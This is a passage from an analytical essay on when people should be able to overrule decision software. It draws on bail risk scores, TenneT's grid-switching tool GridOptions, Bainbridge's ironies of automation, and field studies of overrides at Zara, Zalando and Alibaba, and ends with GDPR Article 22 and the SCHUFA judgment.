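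Racial fairness doesn't explain the losses either. About a third of the mid-Atlantic judges released white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct at more similar rates than the tool did. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate ones weren't generally giving up accuracy for fairness. In New York, the simulated gains could be made while also reducing racial disparities.

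Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone before trial would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or about $30,000 per person. They value the roughly 300 offences a year that the tool could prevent at $2.8 million, or about $9,000 each, using deliberately low estimates of the cost of crime. On these figures, the number of people a court jails matters much more than whether it picks exactly the right ones. A risk score can't determine how many people to jail, because that depends on how much crime the public will accept in exchange for jailing fewer people.

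Comparing judges with the tool at equal release rates avoids marking a judge down for releasing more people because she thinks jail does too much harm. But she still looks worse if she releases a single mother in place of a lower-risk defendant. Angelova and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing defendants of similar race, age, education or severity of charge. In every such group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the tool, so a general preference for releasing young defendants, for instance, can't account for the result. But these tests didn't consider whether defendants had children or jobs, and a judge who gave weight to those factors would look less skilled than she is.

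Even so, unmeasured aims can't easily explain all of judges' decisions. Fairness doesn't require a judge to be harsher for a few shifts because another judge's defendant committed a violent crime. The evidence from elections and from Kentucky suggests that judges have aims besides predicting misconduct, but one of those aims may be to avoid blame, which is a weak reason to give them discretion.

The mid-Atlantic city's law also forbids judges from pursuing most of the other aims. A judge who weighs a defendant's family may be acting humanely, but she isn't following the law. Anyone who thinks the law is too narrow should want to change it for every defendant, rather than leave the outcome to whichever judge is on duty. At sentencing, where judges may lawfully balance several aims, comparing their decisions with a risk score would be much less informative.

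### Who should be allowed to override

If all the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had followed the tool, misconduct would have been 2.4 points lower. If only the weaker group had followed it, misconduct would have been about 2.7 points lower (0.78 × 3.5). Most of the benefit therefore comes from restraining the weaker judges. Letting the stronger judges keep their discretion lowers misconduct by about another 0.3 points, or some 40 offences a year on the paper's figures.

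Knowing which judges override risk scores well may be useful, but a court would struggle to find out. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well each judge performs. Counting each judge's overrides wouldn't help either, and demanding fewer overrides from everyone would restrain good and bad judges alike.

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the information that the best judges use, telling judges which facts to ignore, and giving them regular feedback on the people they released. These are sensible ideas, but the study didn't test them. A better algorithm would also leave judges less to contribute. When the researchers replaced the city's simple points system with a more sophisticated model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

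A court could also make the tool's recommendations to release binding but let judges decide whether to jail anyone else. No algorithm would then jail a person by itself, and judges couldn't jail low-risk defendants in reaction to recent news. But judges also couldn't detain the few low-scoring defendants who are dangerous for reasons the tool doesn't take into account. The mid-Atlantic results don't show how common such defendants are, because they combine overrides to detain with overrides to release.

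The results also don't show how well judges would do with a proper hearing, because the judges in the study mostly decided before they had heard from the defendant or his lawyer. If judges are kept because they can listen to objections and learn facts the tool doesn't have, a five-minute video call after the judge has decided does little to serve that purpose.

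## Operators in power-grid control rooms

One reason to keep human operators in power-grid control rooms is that somebody has to keep the grid running if the software fails. This kind of reason matters much less in bail decisions, where few people would keep a judge mainly in case the risk score stopped working. An operator is only a useful fallback, though, if she can still do the work that the software normally does.

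### Congestion and the loss of one component

Transmission system operators, such as TenneT in the Netherlands and RTE in France, are companies that run high-voltage grids. The engineers in their control rooms are also called operators. These engineers watch the flow of power, take lines out of service for maintenance and try to prevent blackouts.

A line that carries too much power overheats. The grid is congested when expected flows exceed what some part of it can safely carry. Operators must also follow a rule called N-1, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one component. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each at 60% of its limit. If one fails, the other has to carry 120%, so the grid breaks the rule even while both lines are working. If the second line then disconnects as well, its power moves to other lines and may overload them. *A Conceptual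 Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) warns that congestion can cause failures to cascade in this way until they black out a large area.

The common but expensive remedy is redispatch, in which the company pays some power plants to produce less and others to produce more. Congestion cost Germany about €2.8 billion in 2024, according to *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025).

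A cheaper remedy is to change how the lines connect. Inside a substation, lines meet at thick conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the lines into two groups, so some of the power takes a different route. It is hard to know which couplers to open. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, reports that operators search mostly by hand, guided by experience, and then check their ideas in a simulator.

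### An evening with GridOptions

TenneT built GridOptions to do more of that searching. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains how it works.

Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast supply and demand would overload any part of the grid, either with everything working or after the loss of one component. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one very congested day on part of the Dutch grid. With every coupler closed, the normal arrangement, the worst loading after a single failure was above 100% in 23 of the 24 hours, reaching 144% in the early morning and 142% in the evening.

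GridOptions then searches for switching plans, which specify the couplers that will be open in each hour. The first version covers nine substations and allows at most three open couplers at a time. It estimates the flows for every permitted arrangement with a fast approximation, discards arrangements that would cause an overload, and gives priority to those that could stay in place for many hours. It combines these into full-day plans and selects 20 to 30 that differ from one another.

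The software then runs the selected plans through the more exact simulator that operators already use. A dashboard shows each plan's highest loading in each hour and how much switching it requires, with warnings in yellow and red. The operator can open a plan to see what would happen after each possible failure. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removes the overloads in all but one hour. The operator then chooses a plan and carries it out herself.

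The tool offers a menu of options, so the operator can't simply accept or reject its advice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this makes people less likely to rely on the software too much or too little, but they don't report testing that claim. The menu also makes *r* and *w* hard to apply, because there is no single recommendation to count as right or wrong.

Choosing a plan is partly a matter of preference. Groeneveld and colleagues, who used a different algorithm, found 83 distinct trade-offs for their congested day, none of which beat another on every count. One kept the worst loading to about 80% but required five changes of arrangement, while others stayed under 100% with a single change. Switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error, so the better plan depends on how much switching an extra safety margin is worth. Because a company could settle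 that with a fixed rule, a better reason to ask an operator is that, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, she may have information that wasn't available when the software ran.

The version that TenneT first put in the control room was more limited. The calculations were slow, and Viebahn and colleagues feared that a new set of plans every evening would overwhelm operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it. They therefore gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, with fresh simulations each day, and intended to revise the list about once a month after going through new plans with them. TenneT can therefore use only as many of the software's plans as its operators can learn. This is a drawback of leaving the decision to a person, though Viebahn and colleagues don't measure it.

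### Better plans in simulation

Viebahn and colleagues, who developed the tool, report that fairly simple plans from it often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, and that its plans are significantly better than those operators often consider. They left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review, cites a similar finding from a 2016 study of the PJM grid in the eastern United States, in which computed switching solutions were better than those based on operators' knowledge and earlier studies.

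*Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes a test of another method on 71 past days in Germany. The method reduced simulated redispatch by about 7% compared with no switching optimization. If costs fell in proportion, Germany would have saved roughly €190 million in 2024. The real saving would probably be smaller, since operators already do some switching by hand.

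These results show that software can find good plans. But they don't include a comparison between an operator using the software and the software alone, so we can't tell from them whether the operator's final choice improves the outcome.

There is better evidence that operators know things the software leaves out. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed grid arrangements to European operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The operators raised issues such as voltage, the amount of switching and coordination with neighbouring grids. The German research project *InnOpTEM* likewise concluded that operators would still have to check its proposed plans extensively, for example for short-circuit currents and for power pushed into lower-voltage grids.

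This supports keeping a person who has information the tool lacks, at least for now. But Westerbeck and colleagues collected the objections to turn them into constraints for the software. Once the software includes a constraint, the operator no longer needs to remember it. Her advantage may shrink, much as a child-protection worker's would if the scoring tool could use the caller's allegation.

### When there is no time to ask

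Other parts of the grid already act without human approval. If lightning strikes a line, a device called a protective relay detects the abnormal current and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, often within about a tenth of a second. If an operator had to approve this, the equipment would be damaged before she finished reading the alarm. She couldn't usefully supervise the relay either, so people can step in only after it has acted.

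Engineers choose a protective relay's settings beforehand, test them and answer for them, so accountability doesn't always require somebody to approve each decision. This works partly because a relay only has to recognize a fault and disconnect the equipment, whereas a plan for the next day involves trade-offs across a whole region. Relays can help a blackout spread, because each one protects its own equipment and the power then moves elsewhere. Grid companies accept that risk because waiting for a person would be worse.

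Planning for congestion allows much more time. TenneT's operators can wait about an hour for GridOptions in the evening. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), doing this work manually typically takes about 45 minutes in Germany, and Belgian operators try to find a solution in under 30. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which software recommended switching actions in less than a second and left the final decision to the operator.

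When advice arrives that fast, the remaining delay is the time an operator needs to evaluate it. If she needs ten minutes to check a plan and the line will overheat in five, she can only approve the plan unchecked or let the line overheat. A company that wants her judgment in such cases has to get it beforehand, for instance by having her approve plans for particular emergencies.

More of the grid's problems may become too fast for people to handle. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has seen data centres and other large customers change their demand within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses", as POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center* (2026) reports. In July 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards for these customers by the end of the year. Here too,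 people would exercise control by setting rules beforehand.

### The reasons for keeping an operator

One reason to leave slower decisions to operators is that emergencies are rare. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that an AI could act erratically in a natural disaster that its training data hardly covered. This concern is sensible for software that learns from past data, although it is an expert judgment rather than a measured failure rate. It applies less to GridOptions, which calculates flows from a model of the grid. GridOptions can still fail if the forecast is wrong or the model omits something important. For example, the fast approximation that Groeneveld and colleagues used doesn't check voltage. Gaps in voltage control contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, according to *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under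 High Renewable Penetrations* (2026).

But an event that is missing from the training data may also be new to the operator. The same paper notes that wind and solar power can produce flows quite unlike those operators have seen. Data centres are another example. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC examined nearly 33,300 megawatts of data-centre load and found that grid models couldn't predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance. Without better information, an operator may not be able to predict it either. People can sometimes reason through unfamiliar situations. Marot and colleagues count on that flexibility, but they don't measure how often it works in an emergency.

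Operators also have limited time to explore possible scenarios. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, quoted in POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, said that there can be billions of plausible scenarios and that operators evaluate only a handful. He has an interest in the comparison because he develops AI models of the grid, but operators do face this limit.

The danger of cascading failure is a reason to check every plan carefully, whether a person or a machine does the checking. It is a better argument for predictable behaviour than for human approval as such. RAND's researchers found in thousands of simulations that the performance of the whole grid eventually began to slip as more grid operators used AI. Those without AI struggled to understand the unexpected moves of those with it. Operators who review each plan might minimise such surprises, but neighbouring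 companies could also do so by sharing plans in advance.

Formal rules partly determine who is responsible. NERC certifies individual operators, and its standards require grid companies to put certified people in real-time control positions. Software can't hold that certificate. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an AI decision that breaks a reliability standard would lead to the same enforcement as a human one. It advises electricity generators to require a human in the loop for safety-critical decisions, which is prudent but isn't evidence that the person prevents violations. Under NERC's guidelines, penalties also depend on the company's conduct, such as whether it reported the violation itself, so the company could be held responsible even if software had made the decision.

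Companies also need to be able to reconstruct a decision afterwards. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities couldn't establish what an AI system had read, what it did and why. ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of AI there partly to the difficulty of explaining AI output, and describes much of ERCOT's own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast battery charge and the demand of large customers, but listed advice to operators during emergencies only as a possible future use. Its more recent work with MIT, described in *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026), concerns planning new connections to the grid, another task that people do long in advance.

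Poor records are a good reason not to let an AI system control the grid, but adding an operator does little to improve them. If she approves a plan she can't explain, the log records her approval but not why the software proposed the plan. Better documentation would help more. The Electric Power Research Institute has started a project to produce templates for recording AI risks and a framework for different levels of autonomy. NERC is among the founding members, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

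### Bainbridge's ironies

All of these reasons depend on the operator being good at her job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to undermine that skill.

Her argument starts with how engineers design such systems. They see people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. In practice, those tasks are monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the routine work was, because something unusual has happened and there may be little time. Operators therefore need to be more skilled than before, but they gain skill through practice, and the machine now does the work they used to practice on.

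Monitoring a system doesn't replace practice at controlling it. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't pay close attention for long to a screen where almost nothing happens. An operator who has only been watching may also know little about the current state of the system when she suddenly has to control it. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than she does, she will have trouble judging whether its decisions are right.

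The problem may not show for years, because the first people to supervise an automated system usually learned the job by doing it and have skills that the next generation will never acquire. The same concern arose about hotline workers in Allegheny County who had never screened a call without a score. Bainbridge also saw that the most reliable systems may need the most spent on training, since their operators get the least practice at taking over.

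Marot and colleagues apply this to the grid. They fear that operators who get persuasive recommendations will gradually lose their detailed knowledge of their own area, which could be catastrophic when the software fails. GridOptions probably poses little danger of this now, because operators study its plans the evening before and can still search by hand if it breaks down. The danger would grow if software controlled the grid in real time and people only supervised it, as some forecasters expect.

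### Colonoscopies without the AI

Bainbridge reasoned from how people learn and remember. Measurements of skill loss from AI are still scarce, and the best-known come from the 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, mentioned earlier. The AI system highlights possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after. This comparison is useful for the fallback argument because it shows how doctors who have become used to AI perform without it.

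Doctors found at least one adenoma, the precancerous growth they were looking for, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain it either.

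But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to start using AI, and both the patients and the workload differed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths without having lost any skill. Even with AI, doctors found an adenoma in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, compared with 28.4% without it in the first. Either the AI failed to make up for a loss of skill, or something else lowered the rate both with and without AI.

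The study therefore suggests that AI may erode skill, but doesn't prove it. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability, so it would help to know whether the rate recovered. Spotting a growth on a video isn't much like planning the flows on a grid. Operators might forget how to plan more slowly than doctors lose the habit of looking closely, or they might forget more quickly because they would rarely have to plan unaided.

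### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the system by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them regular practice in a simulator. Marot and colleagues also recommend training and manual problem-solving. Simulators let operators rehearse a blackout without causing one, but as Bainbridge noted, nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. Simulator practice may still teach general methods that help with an unfamiliar fault, and it is easier to arrange than manual control of a real grid that is close to its limits.

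Another proposal is to change the tool so that using it provides practice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that GridOptions could let operators enter their own plan and compare it with the software's. It could also alert them when it recommends something they haven't seen before, or ask whether a recommendation fits what they know about the grid. An operator who has to think of a plan first keeps using her skill, and the software can't influence that first attempt.

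The suggestion is plausible, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues haven't tested it, and evidence from other fields is mixed. Researchers in the Swedish mammography trial told radiologists to read the images before turning on the software's marks, but didn't test whether that order helped. Child-protection teams in Douglas County made an assessment before seeing the score, and mostly defended their assessment afterwards. An operator who has spent half an hour on a plan might be equally reluctant to give it up for a better one. Making her own plan first would also take time that she may not have on a busy evening.

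Grid companies can settle this more easily than courts or child-protection agencies, because they can replay the same congested day in a simulator as often as they like. They could have some operators write a plan before seeing the software's suggestions and show others the suggestions immediately. They could then plant mistakes in some of the suggested plans and count how many each group caught. Turning the software off after several months would show which group could still manage without it.

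## Managers who may overrule hiring, pricing and packing software

A retailer can test whether its managers improve on the software's decisions by following the software for some products or stores, letting managers overrule it for others, and comparing the profits. Several companies have run similar tests on pricing, stocking and box packing. In hiring, economists have compared managers who often overrule the recommendations of a hiring test with managers who seldom do.

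### A job test with three colours

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Staff turnover is expensive for these firms because they pay recruits for several weeks of training, and half of the recruits who left did so within 99 days.

The firms adopted an online test of applicants' skills and personality. An algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers could see the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. They did better with the test than without it, as their recruits stayed about 25% longer.

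To see whether the managers' own judgment helped, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions. A manager makes an exception when she hires a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Suppose she has two jobs to fill and ten applicants, five green, three yellow and two red. If she hires one green and one yellow, she makes four exceptions, because she hired the yellow over the four remaining greens. The most she could have made is 16, by hiring both reds over the other eight applicants. Her exception rate is therefore 4/16, or 25%. The average in the study was 22%.

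Managers who made more exceptions hired worse people, which suggests that they didn't make exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant. At the same location and with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than another's hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. The test also helped less where managers often ignored it. Based on the paper's estimates, it lengthened recruits' stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one whose rate was one standard deviation higher.

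Some exceptions have an innocent explanation. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. But the result held when they considered only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also looked at applicants who were passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be chance.

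Managers who made many exceptions did not hire people who produced more per hour, according to figures available for about a quarter of recruits. These figures don't support the idea that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

The study doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. It also doesn't show that the firms should have hired by colour alone, because no firm tried that. The managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Judgment may be worth more in skilled work. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other measures lacked. The final version of the study was published in 2018, and the test was simple by current standards. A better test might leave managers even less to add.

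### Car parts that merchants kept on the shelf

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, made the comparison that the hiring study lacked. They worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose software recommended products to remove from its stores, but whose merchants could decide to keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

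The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, though this estimate is somewhat uncertain because it was only borderline significant in several of the researchers' checks. The difference between kinds of product was much clearer, with overrides raising profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowering them on those whose sales were stable or falling.

A likely reason is that a growing product has a short sales history, which gives the software little to learn from. A merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age when a certain part wears out. For an old product, the sales figures probably contain most of what the merchant knows.

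The retailer could therefore do better than either the merchants or the software alone by letting merchants decide about growing products and using the software for the rest. Agarwal and colleagues likewise suggested dividing chest X-rays between radiologists and AI, but dividing the products is easier because the company knows in advance which ones are growing.

### Blocking some overrides at Zalando

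The online fashion retailer Zalando tried choosing which individual overrides to accept. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at the company. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

Zalando's software sets discounts without needing approval, but category managers can lower a price further. They know about fashion trends that the software may miss, though they must set the same discount in every country, while the software can vary it. Their interventions affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

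In the first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, the company used its software to predict which of the managers' interventions would do badly. It compared the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price. It then blocked some of the interventions predicted to do worst and let others through. Blocking them raised profits, most clearly where the predicted result was worst.

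The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every intervention reduced revenue but had no significant effect on profit, as would be expected if managers' discounts sold more clothes at lower margins. The interventions that the software predicted would do well did raise profits. Blocking those it predicted would do badly seemed to help, as it had in the first experiment, but this time the gain could have been due to chance.

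The first experiment measured actual profits, and on average the company gained by blocking the interventions with the worst forecasts. Such a filter probably sometimes blocks a manager who knows something the software doesn't. The forecast can't account for a trend that isn't in its data, so the software will rate a price based on that trend as a mistake.

Zalando rated each proposed price and didn't need to rate people, whereas a court trying to pick out its better judges does. It had enough products to test whether the ratings were any good.

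### Clearance prices at Zara

Managers can also waste a good tool by overriding it. In 2008 the fashion chain Zara tested software that recommends prices for its end-of-season sales, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software elsewhere but let each country's manager set the final price. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

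Managers rejected many of the prices that software recommended for Zara's winter sale of 2010. According to *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023), they accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where franchises did. Often the software recommended leaving a price unchanged and the manager cut it anyway.

The managers still used an old rule of thumb, which was to cut the price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. Suppose a shop has 600 coats left, sells 100 a week at €60, and has four weeks to go. At that price it will sell 400 coats for €24,000 and have 200 left over. If it cuts the price to €35 and sells all 600, it takes only €21,000. The software would recommend keeping the higher price, but a manager who sees 200 unsold coats may feel that she has failed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found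 that the longer the stock would last, the more likely managers were to depart from the recommendation.

Zara responded in 2011 by showing managers a measure of how much revenue their clearance sales were bringing in, but this had no significant effect. In 2012 it added each manager's result from the same week of the previous year, so that managers could tell whether the current number was good. Adherence at the franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with the countries where Zara owned the stores.

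Zara made each change for everyone at once, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized trial. Among franchise managers, adherence rose by 15 points in the quarter who had followed the software least and fell by almost five in the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that pattern may be chance, since people with unusually high or low results one year tend to be closer to average the next. Revenue was also higher by 2013, but other things had changed by then.

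Still, a meaningful comparison seems to have influenced managers more than an unexplained number did, and it left them free to disagree. The software was an older kind that forecasts demand and calculates a price. Current tools can also explain a price in words, which might persuade more managers, whether or not the price is right.

### Packers who take a bigger box

A company can change a recommendation to suit what people will do, instead of persuading them to follow it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, tried this in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Software there recommends which box packers should use and how they should arrange the items to fill it as fully as possible.

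Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons. Sometimes the packer has information the software lacks and finds a better solution. For example, she might see that a coat will squash into a smaller space. At other times, the software's arrangement is correct but too fiddly, so she gives up and takes a bigger box, wasting both time and cardboard.

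The new algorithm predicted which packages would lead packers to switch to a bigger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages. A simplified calculation shows why this can save money. Let *p* be the chance that the packer will give up on the small box, *c* the cost of the time she wastes if she does, and *m* the extra cost of the bigger box. Recommending the small box costs p(c + m) on average, and recommending the big one costs *m*. The big box is cheaper if

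p > m/(c + m).

If the wasted time costs three cents and the bigger box costs one cent more, the company should recommend the bigger box whenever the packer is more than 25% likely to switch. This wastes some cardboard, but the time saved is worth more.

Sun and colleagues tested the algorithm for two weeks in 2018 on 782,360 packages, with 757 workers, randomly assigning orders to the old software or the new. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, packers switched to a bigger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old software, so it prevented only about a fifth of the switches. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

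How much money Alibaba could save is uncertain. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, put the saving at more than $2.6 million a year, while *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020) gives more than $3 million. Both figures are estimates from the university where one of the researchers worked.

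### Advice for people who only partly follow it

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses an adviser who knows that people will mix a recommendation with their own opinion. A company can apply the same idea to a forecast. Suppose its software forecasts sales of 120 units, but a manager expects 100 and orders the average of her number and the one she is shown. If the software shows her 120, she will order 110. The company can get the order of 120 it wants by showing her 140 instead.

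The calculation is harder if she may also ask her own AI assistant. Suppose the assistant would answer 90 and she would give all three numbers equal weight. The company's software would then have to show 170 for her to order 120. But if she doesn't ask the assistant, 170 would lead her to order 135. If she is equally likely to ask or not, Liu and Sinchaisri's formula gives a best recommendation of about 149. She would then order about 125 without the assistant or 113 with it, so the company would miss its target of 120 either way.

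Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people and adjusted the company's recommendation to offset the error in the assistant's recommendation. This reduced the average error in people's final forecasts but didn't remove it. One reason is that the adjustment assumed people would abandon their first guess, but they gave it about a third of the weight.

Exaggerating the advice penalizes managers who follow it. A manager who trusts the software completely and orders 140 units will have 20 too many. Managers who discover the exaggeration may also start to discount everything the software shows them, and the company would then need to exaggerate more. Alibaba's approach doesn't have this problem, because a packer who follows the adjusted instruction gets a box that works.

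### Why a firm might keep discretion that loses money

A firm might let managers overrule the software even if it knows that they lose money on average by doing so. One reason is that a few overrides may prevent very expensive mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny each. The penny prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

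Suppose a retailer would make £1 million a year by following its software, but loses 5.77% of that, or £57,700, when managers override it. If those managers also prevented a £100,000 mistake about every 20 months, they would save slightly more than their overrides lost. A short experiment could easily miss this benefit because no such mistake might happen during it. But simple rules can prevent some mistakes without a manager. A company can set a minimum price, and Zalando already limits how far its software can change a price in one week. Managers are more useful for catching mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule against.

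Another reason is that staff may reject a tool they can't influence. In later work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could make small changes to its output. This suggests a firm could allow adjustments of a few per cent and keep most of the tool's advantage. Herrmann (2026) argues more generally in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that control over AI is a psychological need and part of a well-designed job. Hoffman and colleagues warn that restricting managers could demoralize them.

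Zara's experience shows that letting managers overrule a tool isn't enough to get them to accept it. Its managers could change any price, but franchise managers still rejected more than half of the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite an electronics company whose experts were overriding their stock software more than 80% of the time after a year.

Acceptance also matters only if the firm needs its staff's cooperation. Zara couldn't easily impose prices on franchises that were free to set their own, and Alibaba can't force packers to follow a diagram. But Zalando's software already sets most prices without anyone's approval. A manager there who dislikes the software can complain or resign, but the price will change anyway. At a firm like that, the case for giving managers discretion to win their acceptance depends mainly on morale, and none of these field studies measured how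 much morale is worth.

A third reason to let managers overrule the software is to keep them making an effort. A recruiter who has to follow a hiring test has little reason to interview carefully, because she can't use what she learns. If the firm later needs her judgment, she may be out of practice, as Bainbridge feared control-room operators would be. The argument is sensible, but there is little evidence from companies. When franchise managers at Zara had more prices to set, they became slightly more likely to accept the software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that they tended to "let the algorithm do the thinking". These managers had full discretion, so being free to decide didn't guarantee that they would make the effort. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers with more prices to set became more likely to depart from the recommendations, but they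 apparently fell back on their old rule of thumb rather than thinking harder.

Overrides can also show a firm what its software is missing. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several cases in which researchers improved an algorithm after working out why people departed from it. Huelden and colleagues describe another field experiment, in which researchers built a model of a company's salespeople from prices they had set, and the model's recommendations raised profits. A firm can learn from overrides without carrying out every one. It can let managers propose prices, block a random share of the proposals, as Zalando did, and compare the results.

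## Laws that require a human decision

Some laws require a person to make the final decision. In California, an insurer can't let software refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, however accurate the software is. A retailer, by contrast, can stop its managers from overruling software if it finds that they lose money by doing so. California's rule is also stricter than Medicare's payment rules for radiology, which make automated readings unprofitable but don't ban them.

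A law that requires a human decision has to define what the person must do, or a company could comply by paying somebody to click "approve" on every case. Some laws depend on whether a person took part in the decision, some on whether the person could have changed it, and some on what the person looked at before deciding.

### The European limit on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

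The rule has three exceptions. Software can decide alone if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorizes automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

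A lender can therefore have an employee decide every application, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can rely on an exception and provide an employee for applicants who object. If an employee approves each refusal unread, the decisions still count as "solely" automated under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. The authorities don't count a token gesture as human involvement, and they expect the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. But a refused applicant can't tell from an employee's signature on the letter whether that employee read her file.

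### A credit score that counts as the decision

A lender can also buy its scores from another company, which does the calculation while the lender makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but wouldn't disclose which factors it had used or how much weight each had, because it considered them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Lenders generally don't know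 how SCHUFA calculates a score, so they couldn't have explained it to her either.

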